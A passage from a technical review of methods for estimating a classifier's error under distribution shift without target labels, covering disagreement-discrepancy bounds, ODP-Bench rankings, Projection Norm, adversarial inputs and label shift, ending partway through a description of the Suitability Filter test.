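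On the image data, however, ODD with logits failed on 6.6% of shifts although $\delta$ was 1%. Mishra and Liu suspect that it sometimes overestimates the overlap. ODD's extra assumption is that, within the overlap, the classifier's mistakes make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. This can be false even when the overlap is measured perfectly. Suppose an ordinary subpopulation shift increases a group's share of the inputs from 20% in the source to 30% in the target, and the classifier is wrong on half of the group. These mistakes account for 10% of the source and 15% of the target, so the assumption fails.

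ODD would give target inputs from this group a weight of $30/(20+30)=0.6$. Disagreeing on the whole group would then count for 18 points on the target and 20 on the source, so the critic would score higher by agreeing. The bound would leave out the 5 points that the group adds to the true error, unless the critic's excess disagreement elsewhere made up for them.

### A flaw in the critic's training

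The critic cannot be trained on the discrepancy directly, because a count of disagreements does not change smoothly with the critic's parameters. Researchers use a smooth substitute. For source inputs, Rosenfeld and Garg use the standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards agreement. For target inputs with $K$ possible classes, they use

$$\ell_{\mathrm{dis}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\Big(s_y-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}s_c\Big)\Big)$$

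where $y$ is the class that the classifier predicts and $s_c$ is the critic's logit for class $c$. The loss falls as the logit for $y$ drops below the average of the others.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, minimizing this combined loss need not maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can be any function. This means the loss is not Bayes consistent. ODD's version has the same flaw.

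A critic that disagrees with the classifier on the whole group that makes up 20% of the source and 30% of the target adds 20 points of disagreement on the source and 30 on the target. This raises the discrepancy by 10 points, so the best critic disagrees. But with ten classes, the critic that minimizes the original loss gives the classifier's predicted class a probability of 13.2% and every other class 9.6%. The predicted class is still the most likely, so the critic agrees and the discrepancy comes out 10 points too low. The same happens for any input that is between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source. Underestimating the discrepancy makes the bound look tight when it may be below the true error.

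Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for the target inputs,

$$\ell_{\mathrm{new}}=-\log(1-q_y)$$

where $q_y$ is the critic's probability for the classifier's class. They claim to prove that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that if the classifier's class is the critic's top choice, its probability must exceed one half. That is true only with two classes. For the same group, the new loss is lowest when $q_y=0.4$, however the critic divides the remaining 60%:

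| Loss | Classifier's class | Other nine classes | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2% | 9.6% each | Agrees |
| New, remainder spread evenly | 40% | 6.7% each | Agrees |
| New, remainder on one class | 40% | 60% on one, 0% on the rest | Disagrees |

The last two rows have exactly the same loss, but only the last has the largest discrepancy. Minimizing the new loss can therefore produce the best critic, but is not guaranteed to. The proof that the original loss is inconsistent does not depend on this step.

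The experimental case for the new loss doesn't depend on it either. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Its advantage was greater when Marchant and colleagues altered target inputs to make the bound fail. It also improved a related test that detects harmful shifts. On heart-disease data with five classes and ten target samples, the area under the test's ROC curve rose from 0.82 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

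With either loss, the bound failed more often than the allowed rate $\delta$ when $\delta$ was small. This is weak evidence against the bound, because with so few shifts a handful of failures is enough to exceed $\delta$. But it differs from Rosenfeld and Garg's finding that the failure rate stayed within $\delta$.

The new loss makes it easier for the critic to disagree on inputs that are somewhat more common in the target, which raises the bound. ODD discourages disagreement on those inputs, which lowers it. The bound is valid whenever the critic's discrepancy is at least that of the true labelling, so the critic doesn't always need to reach the largest possible discrepancy. But nobody can tell from unlabelled data how much lower the discrepancy can safely be. In Mishra and Liu's tests with logits, ODD reduced the average gap by about 3 points and raised the number of failures from one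 to six in about 90 shifts.

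## Do results on corrupted images carry over to natural shifts?

Much of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from CIFAR-10-C and other sets of corrupted images, where most scores follow the error closely. Researchers who later tried the same scores on natural shifts often got much weaker results. Projection Norm, for example, had an average $R^2$ of 0.95 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.14 on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles. The kind of shift is not the only difference between these two tests, though, because the first followed one network at a time over many datasets and the second appears to have mixed several networks.

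### One network on many datasets, or many networks on one

Deng and colleagues distinguish two test designs. In dataset-centric evaluation, researchers compute one classifier's score on many shifted datasets and check whether the score follows the error. The original tests of Projection Norm had this design, which suits a hospital that wants to know how its classifier will do on images from several new scanners. In model-centric evaluation, researchers compute the scores of many classifiers on one target dataset and check whether the scores rank the classifiers correctly. This suits a hospital that has one new scanner and must choose between classifiers.

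A score can track each network's error across datasets but fail to rank networks on a single dataset, or the reverse. Suppose a score equals the error plus a constant that depends on the network, 40 points for network A and zero for network B. Plotted against error over many datasets, each network's scores lie on a perfect line. But on a dataset where A has an error of 10% and B has an error of 30%, A scores 50 and B scores 30, so B gets the better score despite its higher error. If the constant depended on the dataset instead, the score would rank the networks perfectly on every dataset, but it could be misleading about which datasets are hard for a given network.

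Deng and colleagues ran the same twelve scores in both designs. For single CIFAR-10 networks over many datasets, average confidence had an average $R^2$ of 0.891, but when they used it to rank 65 networks on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest Gaussian noise, the rank correlation was 0.049. The corresponding values were 0.902 and 0.220 for ATC, and 0.992 and 0.939 for the nuclear norm, which did well in both designs. The noisy images are a corrupted dataset, so confidence can fail at ranking networks even without a natural shift. ATC also showed the opposite pattern, with an $R^2$ of only 0.41 for the ConvNeXt network over the ImageNet-C datasets but a correlation of 0.994 when ranking a large collection of models on ImageNet-V2.

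### Why parameter distances don't compare across networks

Ranking networks is especially hard with Projection Norm because its distance depends on the size of the network. If every parameter moves by 0.001, the distance is 3.3 for a network with 11 million parameters and 6.6 for one with 44 million. The larger network would appear to have the higher error even if both made the same mistakes.

Correcting for the number of parameters would not be enough. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged but changes how far the parameters move in training. The pretrained starting point and the learning rate also affect this distance. An engineer could avoid these problems by fitting a separate line for each network, but with 20 networks and 90 labelled shifted datasets, that would take 1,800 training runs.

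### What ODP-Bench found

*ODP-Bench* (Yu et al., ICCV 2025) is a model-centric test of ten scoring methods on 29 target datasets and 1,444 trained networks. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues compute the rank correlation between a method's scores and the networks' true accuracies, and they count the method as effective if the correlation is above 0.7. They rank networks of different architectures together, as an engineer choosing among available networks would usually have to do. Some earlier papers ranked only networks of the same architecture and mostly reported correlations above 0.95.

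The table shows the four methods that did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a network's prediction stays the same after small changes to the input. COTT is the thresholded version of Confidence Optimal Transport, and the agreement method is based on agreement-on-the-line. The last column shows how many of the ten methods were effective.

| Target data | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods |
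|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 0.617 | 0.530 | 0.740 | 0.839 | 2 |
| NICO++ (objects against new backgrounds) | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 9 |
| ObjectNet (objects from unusual viewpoints) | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.845 | 5 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.669 | 0.540 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0 |
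| TerraInc (wildlife cameras) | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.296 | −0.513 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
| Waterbirds (birds against misleading backgrounds) | 0.219 | −0.194 | 0.473 | −0.883 | 1 |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 0.392 | 0.027 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.052 | −0.786 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19, COTT on 18, and neighbourhood invariance on 15 of the 27 for which the benchmark gives a result. No other method was effective on more than seven. These four methods use quite different information, so the results don't show that one kind is best. None of the four is safe to use on every dataset. On Camelyon17, agreement has a correlation of −0.637, so it tends to rank worse networks above better ones. Baek and colleagues' linearity check had already flagged this dataset.

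Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on synthetic corruptions but cannot deal with the variety of natural shifts. Average correlations of 0.63 over the four corrupted datasets and 0.36 over the other 25 support this conclusion. But corrupted datasets are not always easier than natural ones. Nearly all methods were effective on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, but only four were effective on ImageNet-C and two on TinyImageNet-C. By comparison, nine were effective on NICO++ and six on RxRx1, a natural dataset of cell images from different laboratory batches.

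One method, Meta-Distribution Energy (MDE), makes all of these averages misleadingly low. MDE is a score computed from the raw outputs, and its correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets. On CIFAR-10-C the correlation is −0.832, so MDE ranks the networks in roughly the reverse of the correct order. Reversing its sign would make it the tenth effective method there and raise the dataset's average from 0.75 to 0.91. If we reverse the sign on every dataset, the averages become about 0.75 for corrupted data and 0.42 for the rest, so the gap remains.

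A correlation also depends on which networks the researchers rank. MaNo, a score introduced in *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), measures how concentrated the predicted probabilities are. On iWildCam, Deng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.931 for MaNo, while ODP-Bench found 0.023. Deng and colleagues ranked 66 networks with different architectures and learning rates, and measured performance by macro-F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. ODP-Bench ranked 90 other networks and used accuracy, so we can't tell whether the choice of networks or the performance measure matters more. On PACS, a set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, COTT's correlation rose from 0.636 to 0.831 when Yu and colleagues trained the networks with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

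The choice of statistic also matters. On Office-Home's photographs, MaNo had an $R^2$ of 0.912 but a rank correlation of 0.475, because a few networks with accuracies below 40% largely determined the fitted line. On its product images, the Dispersion Score had an $R^2$ of 0.475 but a rank correlation of 0.793, because the relationship was curved. So a high $R^2$ in one paper and a low rank correlation in another don't necessarily contradict each other.

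### Failures under spurious correlation

The strongest reversals in ODP-Bench come from Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, its three tests of subpopulation shift. In each, the target is the subgroup on which classifiers do worst. CelebA's training images show mostly blond women and dark-haired men, while the target shows mostly blond men. A network can learn to use a person's sex as a cue for hair colour. It then labels blond men as not blond, often with high confidence.

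This can make the estimates too optimistic and can also reverse a ranking by confidence. Suppose one network ignores the cue and classifies 80% of blond men correctly, with average confidence of 80%. Another relies on the cue and classifies 30% correctly, with average confidence of 95%. Average confidence ranks the second network higher. In Garg and colleagues' artificial problem, ATC's estimate stayed correct however much the spurious correlation changed. But ATC's correlations of 0.219, 0.392 and 0.052 on these three datasets suggest that real networks don't fit that problem's assumptions closely enough for the result to help.

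Yu and colleagues tested their explanation on PACS. They split the target by class, so each test again involved a single subgroup, but without a strong spurious correlation. The average correlation for five methods ranged from 0.637 to 0.786 across the seven classes. The same average was 0.72 on the whole of PACS, 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. So a target with only one class isn't enough to make these methods fail, and spurious correlation is the more likely cause.

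The test has two limitations. PACS differs from the other three datasets in ways besides the spurious correlation, and its subgroups weren't chosen for being the hardest. A cleaner experiment would use the same kind of images and vary only the strength of the spurious correlation in training. The test also left out methods that need a variety of classes in the target, including COT and COTT, which had the most extreme reversals. COT's correlation was −0.960 on Waterbirds and −0.922 on CelebA.

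COT's assumption about class proportions offers a simpler explanation for its own failures. Suppose 20% of the people in the source are blond, everyone in the target is blond, and two networks make fully confident predictions:

| | Share predicted blond | True error | COT estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| Network B | 40% | 60% | 20% |

COT counts any "blond" predictions above 20% of the total as mistakes, although they are correct. Network B makes more mistakes, but they bring its predictions closer to the source proportions, so COT estimates a lower error for it. A spurious correlation may cause these mistakes, but COT would reverse the ranking whatever their cause.

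The exact size of the correlations on these datasets shouldn't carry much weight. Yu and colleagues ranked 30 networks on each dataset, but these come from only six combinations of architecture and pretraining, with five random seeds each. If networks that differ only in their seeds behave alike, the ranking mostly compares six groups. Correlations close to −1 are still hard to dismiss, but moderate ones could change considerably if the benchmark included other architectures.

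### Severity does not predict failure

The methods can work even when the shift is large. Nine were effective on NICO++ and five on ObjectNet, both of which involve strong shifts. On ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, however, the rank correlation for neighbourhood invariance fell as the corruptions became more severe.

Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because changing the background is mostly covariate shift. They cite earlier measurements in which NICO++ had more covariate shift, and less change in how labels depend on inputs, than other datasets of its kind. This fits the theory, since calibration on the source is more useful when the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed. But measuring that relationship on a new target requires labels, so an engineer without them can't use this explanation to tell in advance whether the target will be easy.

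The apparent cause of a shift isn't a reliable guide to how many methods will work, either. ODP-Bench lists camera location as the cause for ObjectNet, iWildCam and TerraInc, but five methods were effective on ObjectNet and none on the other two. Among datasets with shifts in image style, about half the methods were effective on PACS and Office-Home, which have four styles each, but only two were effective on DomainNet, which has six.

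### From a corrupted line to real images

ODP-Bench's results are about ranking networks, but someone with a single network needs to know whether a line fitted to corrupted images also predicts the network's error accurately on naturally shifted ones.

Deng and colleagues tested this with a DenseNet image classifier trained on ImageNet. They fitted a line for each score on ImageNet-C and plotted six real datasets against it. For this network, the nuclear norm's line carried over to the real datasets, which lay close to it. The lines for ATC and DoC carried over only partly, because ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet did not fit them.

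A line fitted on one set of corruptions may not even carry over to new corruptions. In the MaNo paper, Xie and colleagues fitted lines for a ResNet18 on ImageNet-C, then applied ten new corruptions, such as warps and colour distortions, to ImageNet-V2. For average confidence and the Dispersion Score, the old and new datasets formed two separate trends. The nuclear norm deviated somewhat from its line, and MaNo stayed close to its own. A high $R^2$ on the original corruptions did not indicate that the scores would differ in this way.

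### Later tests of Projection Norm

ODP-Bench excludes Projection Norm because it needs further training, and Deng and colleagues cite it but don't run it. Much of the later evidence on Projection Norm comes from three papers led by Renchunzi Xie, each of which introduced a competing score: the Dispersion Score paper, the MaNo paper, and *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*. All three use the same Projection Norm measurements on corrupted CIFAR and TinyImageNet images.

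The MaNo paper covers the widest range of shifts. These are the $R^2$ values, averaged over three networks (ResNet18, ResNet50 and a wider version of ResNet50):

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | MaNo | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Corruptions** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
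| ImageNet-C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| **BREEDS, with corruptions** | | | | | |
| Entity-13 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Entity-30 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Living-17 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| **Natural shifts** | | | | | |
| PACS | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Office-Home | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
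| DomainNet | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| RxRx1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The averages here are calculated from the values for each network, because the paper's own averages for Projection Norm and the Dispersion Score are swapped on Entity-13 and Nonliving-26.

On corrupted images, the advantage over ATC that Projection Norm showed in 2022 mostly holds. It is large on TinyImageNet-C, small on CIFAR-10-C, and absent on ImageNet-C, where average confidence does equally well. Projection Norm also has a higher $R^2$ than ATC on three of the four BREEDS datasets. The paper's versions of these datasets come from ImageNet-C, so they are better evidence about corruptions than about natural changes in a population, although the paper presents them as tests of subpopulation shift.

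Projection Norm has much less of an advantage over newer scores. COT, which requires no training, matches or beats it on all eight of these datasets when results are rounded to two decimal places. Xie and colleagues claimed that the Dispersion Score also outperforms Projection Norm, although Projection Norm had the higher $R^2$ on two of their three corrupted datasets. They support the claim partly with their result on the third dataset, corrupted CIFAR-10, and partly with averages from a separate test with unbalanced classes. In that test, the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and the Dispersion Score averaged 0.953 to Projection Norm's 0.873 on CIFAR-10 and 0.961 to 0.948 on CIFAR-100.

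On natural shifts, Projection Norm did worse than plain average confidence on all four datasets in the table. *Leveraging Gradients* reports the same result on two more, Office-31 and Camelyon17. On Camelyon17, Projection Norm had an $R^2$ of 0.737 and average confidence had 0.944. However, the figures for RxRx1 and Camelyon17 are weak evidence. Nearly all the rank correlations for single networks on these two datasets are exactly 1 or 0.5, which suggests that each was computed from about three points.

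We should also be careful about rankings from researchers introducing their own score. In the MaNo paper, MaNo had the best average on all four natural datasets. In ODP-Bench, which used different networks and a different test design, MaNo was effective on only four of 29 datasets. On PACS its correlation was 0.489, compared with 0.708 for ATC. Deng and colleagues also found that MaNo followed accuracy less closely than the nuclear norm, with an average $R^2$ of 0.882 compared with 0.984, although Deng is a co-author of the MaNo paper. Projection Norm's poor results could likewise depend on how researchers proposing competing scores set up the comparison.

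### Natural shift or mixed networks?

The low values on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet may be due more to the test design than to natural shift. *Leveraging Gradients* trained a separate network on each of Office-Home's four domains. Testing each network on the other three domains gives 12 source-target pairs, and the published rank correlations are consistent with 12 points. The MaNo paper gives the same Office-Home figures for Projection Norm. If both papers fitted one line to all 12 pairs, they compared distances across different networks, which Projection Norm was never designed for. The corruption tests treated each network separately.

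Results for other scores without a fixed scale also failed to carry over in the MaNo paper. The Dispersion Score depends on distances between a network's features, and its average $R^2$ fell from 0.97 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to 0.07 on DomainNet. MDE's $R^2$ fell from 0.96 on corrupted CIFAR-10 to 0.05 on PACS. COT and average confidence, which lie between 0 and 1 for any network, did better. Raw disagreement is an exception, since it is also a rate between 0 and 1 but its $R^2$ was only 0.07 on Office-Home. But a separate group working on foundation models also found, in a comparison of several language models, that Projection Norm tracked accuracy much less well than agreement-on-the-line did.

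The evidence against using Projection Norm to choose between networks is therefore fairly strong. The evidence against using it to track a single network's error across natural shifts is much weaker, because these comparisons don't test that case separately. The closest test remains the original one on language inference, where Projection Norm still did better than ATC but left about 40% of the variation in error unexplained. A direct test would fit the line for one ImageNet classifier on ImageNet-C, then measure how far Projection Norm's estimates are from the true errors on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

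## Can any estimator handle adversarial inputs or changed class proportions?

Most scores respond in some way to how much the target differs from the source, so they are least reliable when the size of that difference is a poor guide to the error. Adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes, can drive a classifier's error to 100% even though a person would barely notice the changes. Conversely, if class proportions change so that easy classes become more common, the target may differ a lot from the source while the error falls.

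### Images altered to cause mistakes

To stress-test Projection Norm, Yu and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 test image to make the classifier get it wrong. They limited the change in any pixel to a budget $\varepsilon$, which they varied from 0.25 to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The alterations targeted the classifier only and made no attempt to fool the error estimates. To turn each score into an error rate, they fitted a straight line on CIFAR-10-C and applied it to the altered images. These are the true and estimated errors, in percent:

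| Budget $\varepsilon$ | True error | Average confidence | ATC | Raw disagreement | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 24.6 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 99.9 | −6.2 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 26.4 |
| 8 | 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | below 0 | 28.1 |

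At the largest budget, Projection Norm estimates an error of 28.1%, while every other method estimates a negative error, which is impossible. The classifier is more confident on these images than on any dataset used to fit the line, so the line predicts an error below zero.

Confidence rises because the attack increases the classifier's loss, which grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability of 95% on an unaltered image. A small change might lower that to 40% and raise a wrong class to 55%, so the classifier is wrong with low confidence. A larger budget lets the attack keep raising the loss after the prediction has changed, and the true class might drop to 0.1% while the wrong class rises to 99%. Average confidence therefore reflects some of the damage at small budgets and none at large ones.

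Raw disagreement follows the same pattern with a delay, probably because small changes fool the first network but not always the second, while larger ones lead both to the same wrong class.

Yu and colleagues summarize the test by mean squared error, with error rates written as fractions. Projection Norm scored 0.432 and raw disagreement, the next best, scored 0.796. Taking square roots gives typical misses of about 66 and 89 percentage points. Always guessing 50% would have scored better, at about 0.21. The true error was at least 96% at 11 of the 15 budgets, so a method's score depends mostly on how close its estimates are to 100%.

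"Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm" also claims that Projection Norm is the only method with non-trivial performance on adversarial examples. That is fair for budgets of 2 or more, where no other method gives a positive estimate, but not for small budgets. At 0.25, the true error is 31.4% and Projection Norm's estimate is 7.2%, lower than any other method's. At 0.5, raw disagreement is slightly closer to the true error than Projection Norm. Projection Norm also fails to rank the attacks by severity, since its estimate drops from 31.8% at a budget of 1 to 24.4% at a budget of 3, while the true error rises to 100%.

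The estimates might still work as an alarm. Suppose an engineer investigates whenever the estimated error exceeds 15%. Projection Norm would trigger an investigation at every budget from 0.5 upwards, and average confidence only at 0.25 and 0.5. Using both would flag every altered dataset in the test, which fits the earlier finding that Projection Norm's misses are nearly uncorrelated with those of the confidence methods. But the engineer would not learn how serious the problem was, because the estimate could be about 25% when the classifier was wrong on every image.

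If the engineer also treated unusually high confidence as a warning, they would catch attacks with large budgets, where the estimates are negative, but miss an attack of intermediate strength. The error estimate from average confidence drops from 7.0% at a budget of 0.75 to −0.3% at a budget of 1. If it changes smoothly, it must equal 3.5%, its value on unaltered images, at some budget in between, where the true error is around 90%.

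### Attacks on the upper bound

An attacker who knows that an engineer is monitoring a classifier could alter its inputs to mislead the monitoring as well. Marchant and colleagues tested this on Rosenfeld and Garg's upper bound, which adds the source error, the critic's disagreement discrepancy and a sampling term. Their attack changes target images so that the classifier gets them wrong but the critic still agrees with the classifier. It alters both the images used to train the critic and those used to compute the bound, and retrains the critic as it goes.

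In the earlier worked case, the critic disagreed with the classifier on 40% of target inputs and the bound was 49.8%. Suppose an attacker alters half of those inputs, and the classifier gets all of the altered ones wrong while the critic agrees with it on every one. If the critic still disagrees on 40% of the unaltered half, its disagreement rate across all target inputs falls to 20% and the bound falls to 29.8%, even though the true error is at least 50%.

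A linear critic that uses the classifier's logits is especially vulnerable to adversarial images, because it must give the same output for any two inputs with the same logits. If the altered images produce logits typical of source images, a critic trained to agree with the classifier on source data will also agree with it on the altered images.

Marchant and colleagues ran the attack on eight image datasets and altered 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target inputs. All the classifiers were trained on source data in the ordinary way. They compared three losses for training the critic: Rosenfeld and Garg's original, one that Ginsberg and colleagues proposed in 2023 for detecting harmful shifts, and their own. Training with their own loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in every case when half of the inputs were altered.

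A larger discrepancy is an advantage because it makes the bound higher and therefore safer. But the comparison is only among the three losses, and even the best of the three critics can have a smaller discrepancy than the true labels, in which case the bound may fail. Marchant and colleagues say their adversarial experiments show that the assumptions behind the bound can fail in practice.

Marchant and colleagues' counts for domain-adversarial training give a better idea of how much the choice of loss affects validity. This training involves no altered images, but it weakens the critic in a similar way. With classifiers trained this way, the bound failed 13 times with the original loss and 6 times with the new one. The researchers tested 130 combinations of shift and model across five training methods, two of them domain-adversarial. If the combinations divide evenly over the methods, the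 bound held in 75% of the domain-adversarial cases with the original loss and 88% with the new one. Both are well below the 99% that a user would expect with $\delta = 0.01$, so a better loss doesn't make up for training that makes the shift harder for the critic to detect.

### Classes grouped by difficulty

Yu and colleagues tested label shift on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. They ranked the 100 classes by a ResNet18 classifier's error on each, then split the test set into five groups of 20 classes, from hardest to easiest. Only the class proportions changed, with 80 classes missing from each group.

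Projection Norm typically overpredicted the error on these groups and did worse than the older methods. The five groups are equally large, so their average error is the classifier's error on the whole test set. Reporting the source error for every group would therefore have been right on average. Projection Norm was wrong even on average because its distance grows with any difference between source and target, including differences that don't increase the error.

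Part of the excess may come from sample size, since each group contains 2,000 images and each corrupted dataset contains 10,000. In the linear version of Projection Norm, a smaller target sample can raise the score but not lower it. If networks behave similarly, a line fitted to the larger datasets would overestimate the groups' error even if the classes were equally difficult.

Confidence methods can cope with label shift if the classes that the classifier often gets wrong are also the ones on which it is unsure. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source, and the classifier is wrong on 4% of class A and 16% of class B. The source error is 10%. If class A then makes up 90% of the target, the true error is $0.9\times4\%+0.1\times16\%=5.2\%$. ATC's estimate depends on how the low-confidence inputs are divided between the classes:

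| Share of class A below the threshold | Share of class B below the threshold | ATC estimate, 90% class A | ATC estimate, 90% class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 16% | 4% | 14.8% | 5.2% |
| **True error** | | **5.2%** | **14.8%** |

ATC correctly estimates 10% on the source in all three rows. In the first, it is also right for every mixture of the classes. In the second, its estimate doesn't change with the shift, and in the third, its estimate moves in the wrong direction. Labelled source data is enough to find out which row applies, because label shift leaves the rates within each class unchanged.

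The label-shift method of Lipton and colleagues avoids the problem because it doesn't use confidence. It suits the CIFAR-100 groups in principle, since it allows classes to be missing from the target data, but estimating the confusion rates among 100 classes takes many labelled source images. Yu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### Covariate shift and label shift tested separately

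A method designed for one kind of shift should do best on that kind. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) tests this idea on three related two-class tasks: calibrating a classifier's probabilities to the target, estimating each class's share of the target (quantification), and estimating accuracy.

Moreo proves that a perfect method for any one of these tasks would solve the other two. For example, one can compute class proportions from accuracy by splitting the target inputs by predicted class and estimating accuracy on each part. If the classifier predicts "positive" for 40% of inputs and is right on 90% of those and 80% of the rest, positives make up $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.2=48\%$ of the target. This works only if the accuracy estimate is right for each part, so a method whose errors cancel over the whole target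 would not be enough.

The proof also shows how to turn a method for one task into a method for another. Applying an accuracy estimator separately to each narrow band of predicted probability turns it into a calibrator. Moreo converted ATC, DoC and LEAP this way. LEAP assumes label shift and solves a system of equations for how often each true class receives each prediction.

To test covariate shift, Moreo trained sentiment classifiers on reviews from one source (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp) and gradually replaced the target reviews with ones from another. Positive and negative reviews were equally common in all three. CPCS and TransCal, two calibrators designed for covariate shift, did no better overall than Platt scaling, an old method that fits a curve to source labels and doesn't use the target data. They did consistently beat it when a classifier trained on Yelp's reviews of businesses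 was used on film reviews, probably the largest change of subject in the test. Calibrators made from DoC and from PACC, a quantification method that assumes label shift, were among the three methods with the best average rank.

Methods designed for label shift had a clearer advantage when only the class proportions changed, as they assume. Moreo tested them on ten tabular datasets, drawing target samples that ranged from no positives to all positives. The next table shows the published calibration errors, averaged over the ten datasets, for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose probabilities are usually well calibrated on the source data. Each error is the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates, multiplied by 100, so a value of 1 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points and 4 to a gap of 20.

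| Method | Original task | Assumed shift | Calibration error under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Calibration | None | 3.9 |
| CPCS | Calibration | Covariate shift | 3.7 |
| TransCal | Calibration | Covariate shift | 3.3 |
| LasCal | Calibration | Label shift | 2.2 |
| EMQ | Adjusting probabilities to new class proportions | Label shift | 1.0 |
| ATC, converted | Accuracy estimation | Not specific to either | 3.9 |
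| DoC, converted | Accuracy estimation | Not specific to either | 3.1 |
| LEAP, converted | Accuracy estimation | Label shift | 2.5 |

The three methods that assume label shift have the lowest errors. LEAP also does better than ATC and DoC. However, calibration is a stricter test than estimating one accuracy for a whole target, because errors in different confidence bands can cancel in a single accuracy estimate.

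DoC had some advantage in the label shift experiment because its setup assumed that kind of shift. DoC learns how accuracy depends on confidence from sets of labelled source examples, and for this experiment Moreo drew 100 such sets with varying class proportions. For covariate shift, Moreo drew the sets at random from the source, because producing the right kind of variation would have required labelled target data.

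Even with the right assumption, an estimator can be inaccurate. EMQ alternates between estimating the class proportions and adjusting the classifier's probabilities to them, so it depends on good initial probabilities. It had a lower error than LasCal on nine of the ten datasets with logistic regression, but a higher error on nine of the ten with naive Bayes, which is known for poor calibration. On one of those nine, a dataset of yeast proteins, EMQ's error was 35.1 and LasCal's was 11.4.

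An engineer can check calibration on the source before choosing between EMQ and LasCal, but choosing between covariate shift and label shift is harder. Unlabelled data may fit both assumptions, as in the toy case where the same inputs implied an error of 17% under one and 28% under the other. Knowing how the data arose can sometimes settle the choice, for example if a clinic knows that an outbreak has begun and that its scanners haven't changed. Neither assumption covers an attacker who alters the inputs to cause confident mistakes.

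## When can an estimate support a decision to deploy?

An error estimate can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. Suppose an estimator overstates every classifier's accuracy by 8 points. It still ranks the classifiers correctly, so an engineer can use it to choose between them. The engineer can also use it to decide when to investigate a drop in accuracy, but if the threshold is an estimated accuracy of 80%, true accuracy will already have fallen to 72%. The engineer cannot use it to certify that accuracy has dropped by no more than 5 points, because a true drop of 13 points would appear as a drop of 5.

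Real estimators are harder to use because their bias varies. Choosing between classifiers requires an estimator with a similar bias for every candidate, and the reversed rankings in ODP-Bench show that this can't be assumed. An alarm requires an estimate that changes clearly when the classifier gets much worse and stays steady otherwise. Certification is the most demanding use, because the estimate must not understate the error on the specific target where the classifier will be deployed. Upper bounds on the error are designed to meet this requirement, but they depend on an assumption about the critic.

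### A statistical test for a drop in accuracy

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a test for certification. It needs labelled source data that the classifier has not trained on, split into two parts, and works as follows:

1. Compute twelve signals from the classifier's outputs on each input, such as its confidence, its entropy and its largest logit.
2. On the first part of the source data, fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the classifier is right.
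3. Average the predicted probability of being right over the second part of the source data, and over the unlabelled target inputs. Call the expected values of these averages $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$.
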